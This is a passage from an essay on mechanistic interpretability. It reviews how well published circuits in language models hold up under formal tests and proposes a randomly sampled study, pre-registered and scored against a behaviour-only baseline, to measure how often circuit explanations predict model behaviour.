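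Published circuits vary in quality. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues applied formal tests to six of them. The circuits built into a model by hand behaved as an ideal circuit should, while those discovered in trained models did so to varying degrees. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also tested a task about Python documentation and six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Many of these circuits, like those for indirect objects, reproduced the model's correct answers but missed most of its errors. Researchers had already taken an interest in all these tasks, so circuits for a random sample of tasks would probably do worse.

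### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would sample single predictions from an open model, at random positions in the kinds of text that people use it to read and write. Many tokens are trivial to predict, such as the end of a half-finished word, so the researchers could draw equal numbers from several bands of difficulty and weight the results afterwards, much as the curve team did with photographs. A simple random sample of 300 predictions with a success rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, though stratifying and weighting would change that figure somewhat.

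Researchers who sample predictions also don't have to decide in advance what counts as a task. Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit should cover the examples that share a computation, whatever task they belong to, but they concede that deciding which examples share one is a separate problem. Anyone explaining a prediction should therefore have to state, before testing, which other inputs the explanation covers. Otherwise they could narrow its scope afterwards to exclude every failure.

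The measure of success can't be whether the circuit gives the right answer, since most text has no single right continuation. It has to be whether someone who has only the written explanation can predict what the model does on new inputs within the stated scope, including its mistakes, and what happens when an experimenter swaps one internal representation for another. Some of this is possible without looking inside the model at all, so a second group should make the same predictions after seeing only examples of its inputs and outputs:

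gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy from behaviour alone.

An explanation would count as a success if its gain passed a threshold the researchers had set beforehand. They should give every prediction the same time limit and report all failures. AI agents could do much of the work, and they couldn't rely on remembering a published circuit, as Claude could with the indirect-object task.

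A low success rate would confirm that the famous cases are unusually neat, but it wouldn't refute the model-organism reply, which is about recurring parts. The researchers should therefore also record how often familiar parts, such as heads that copy, suppress or detect repetition, contribute to the unexplained predictions.
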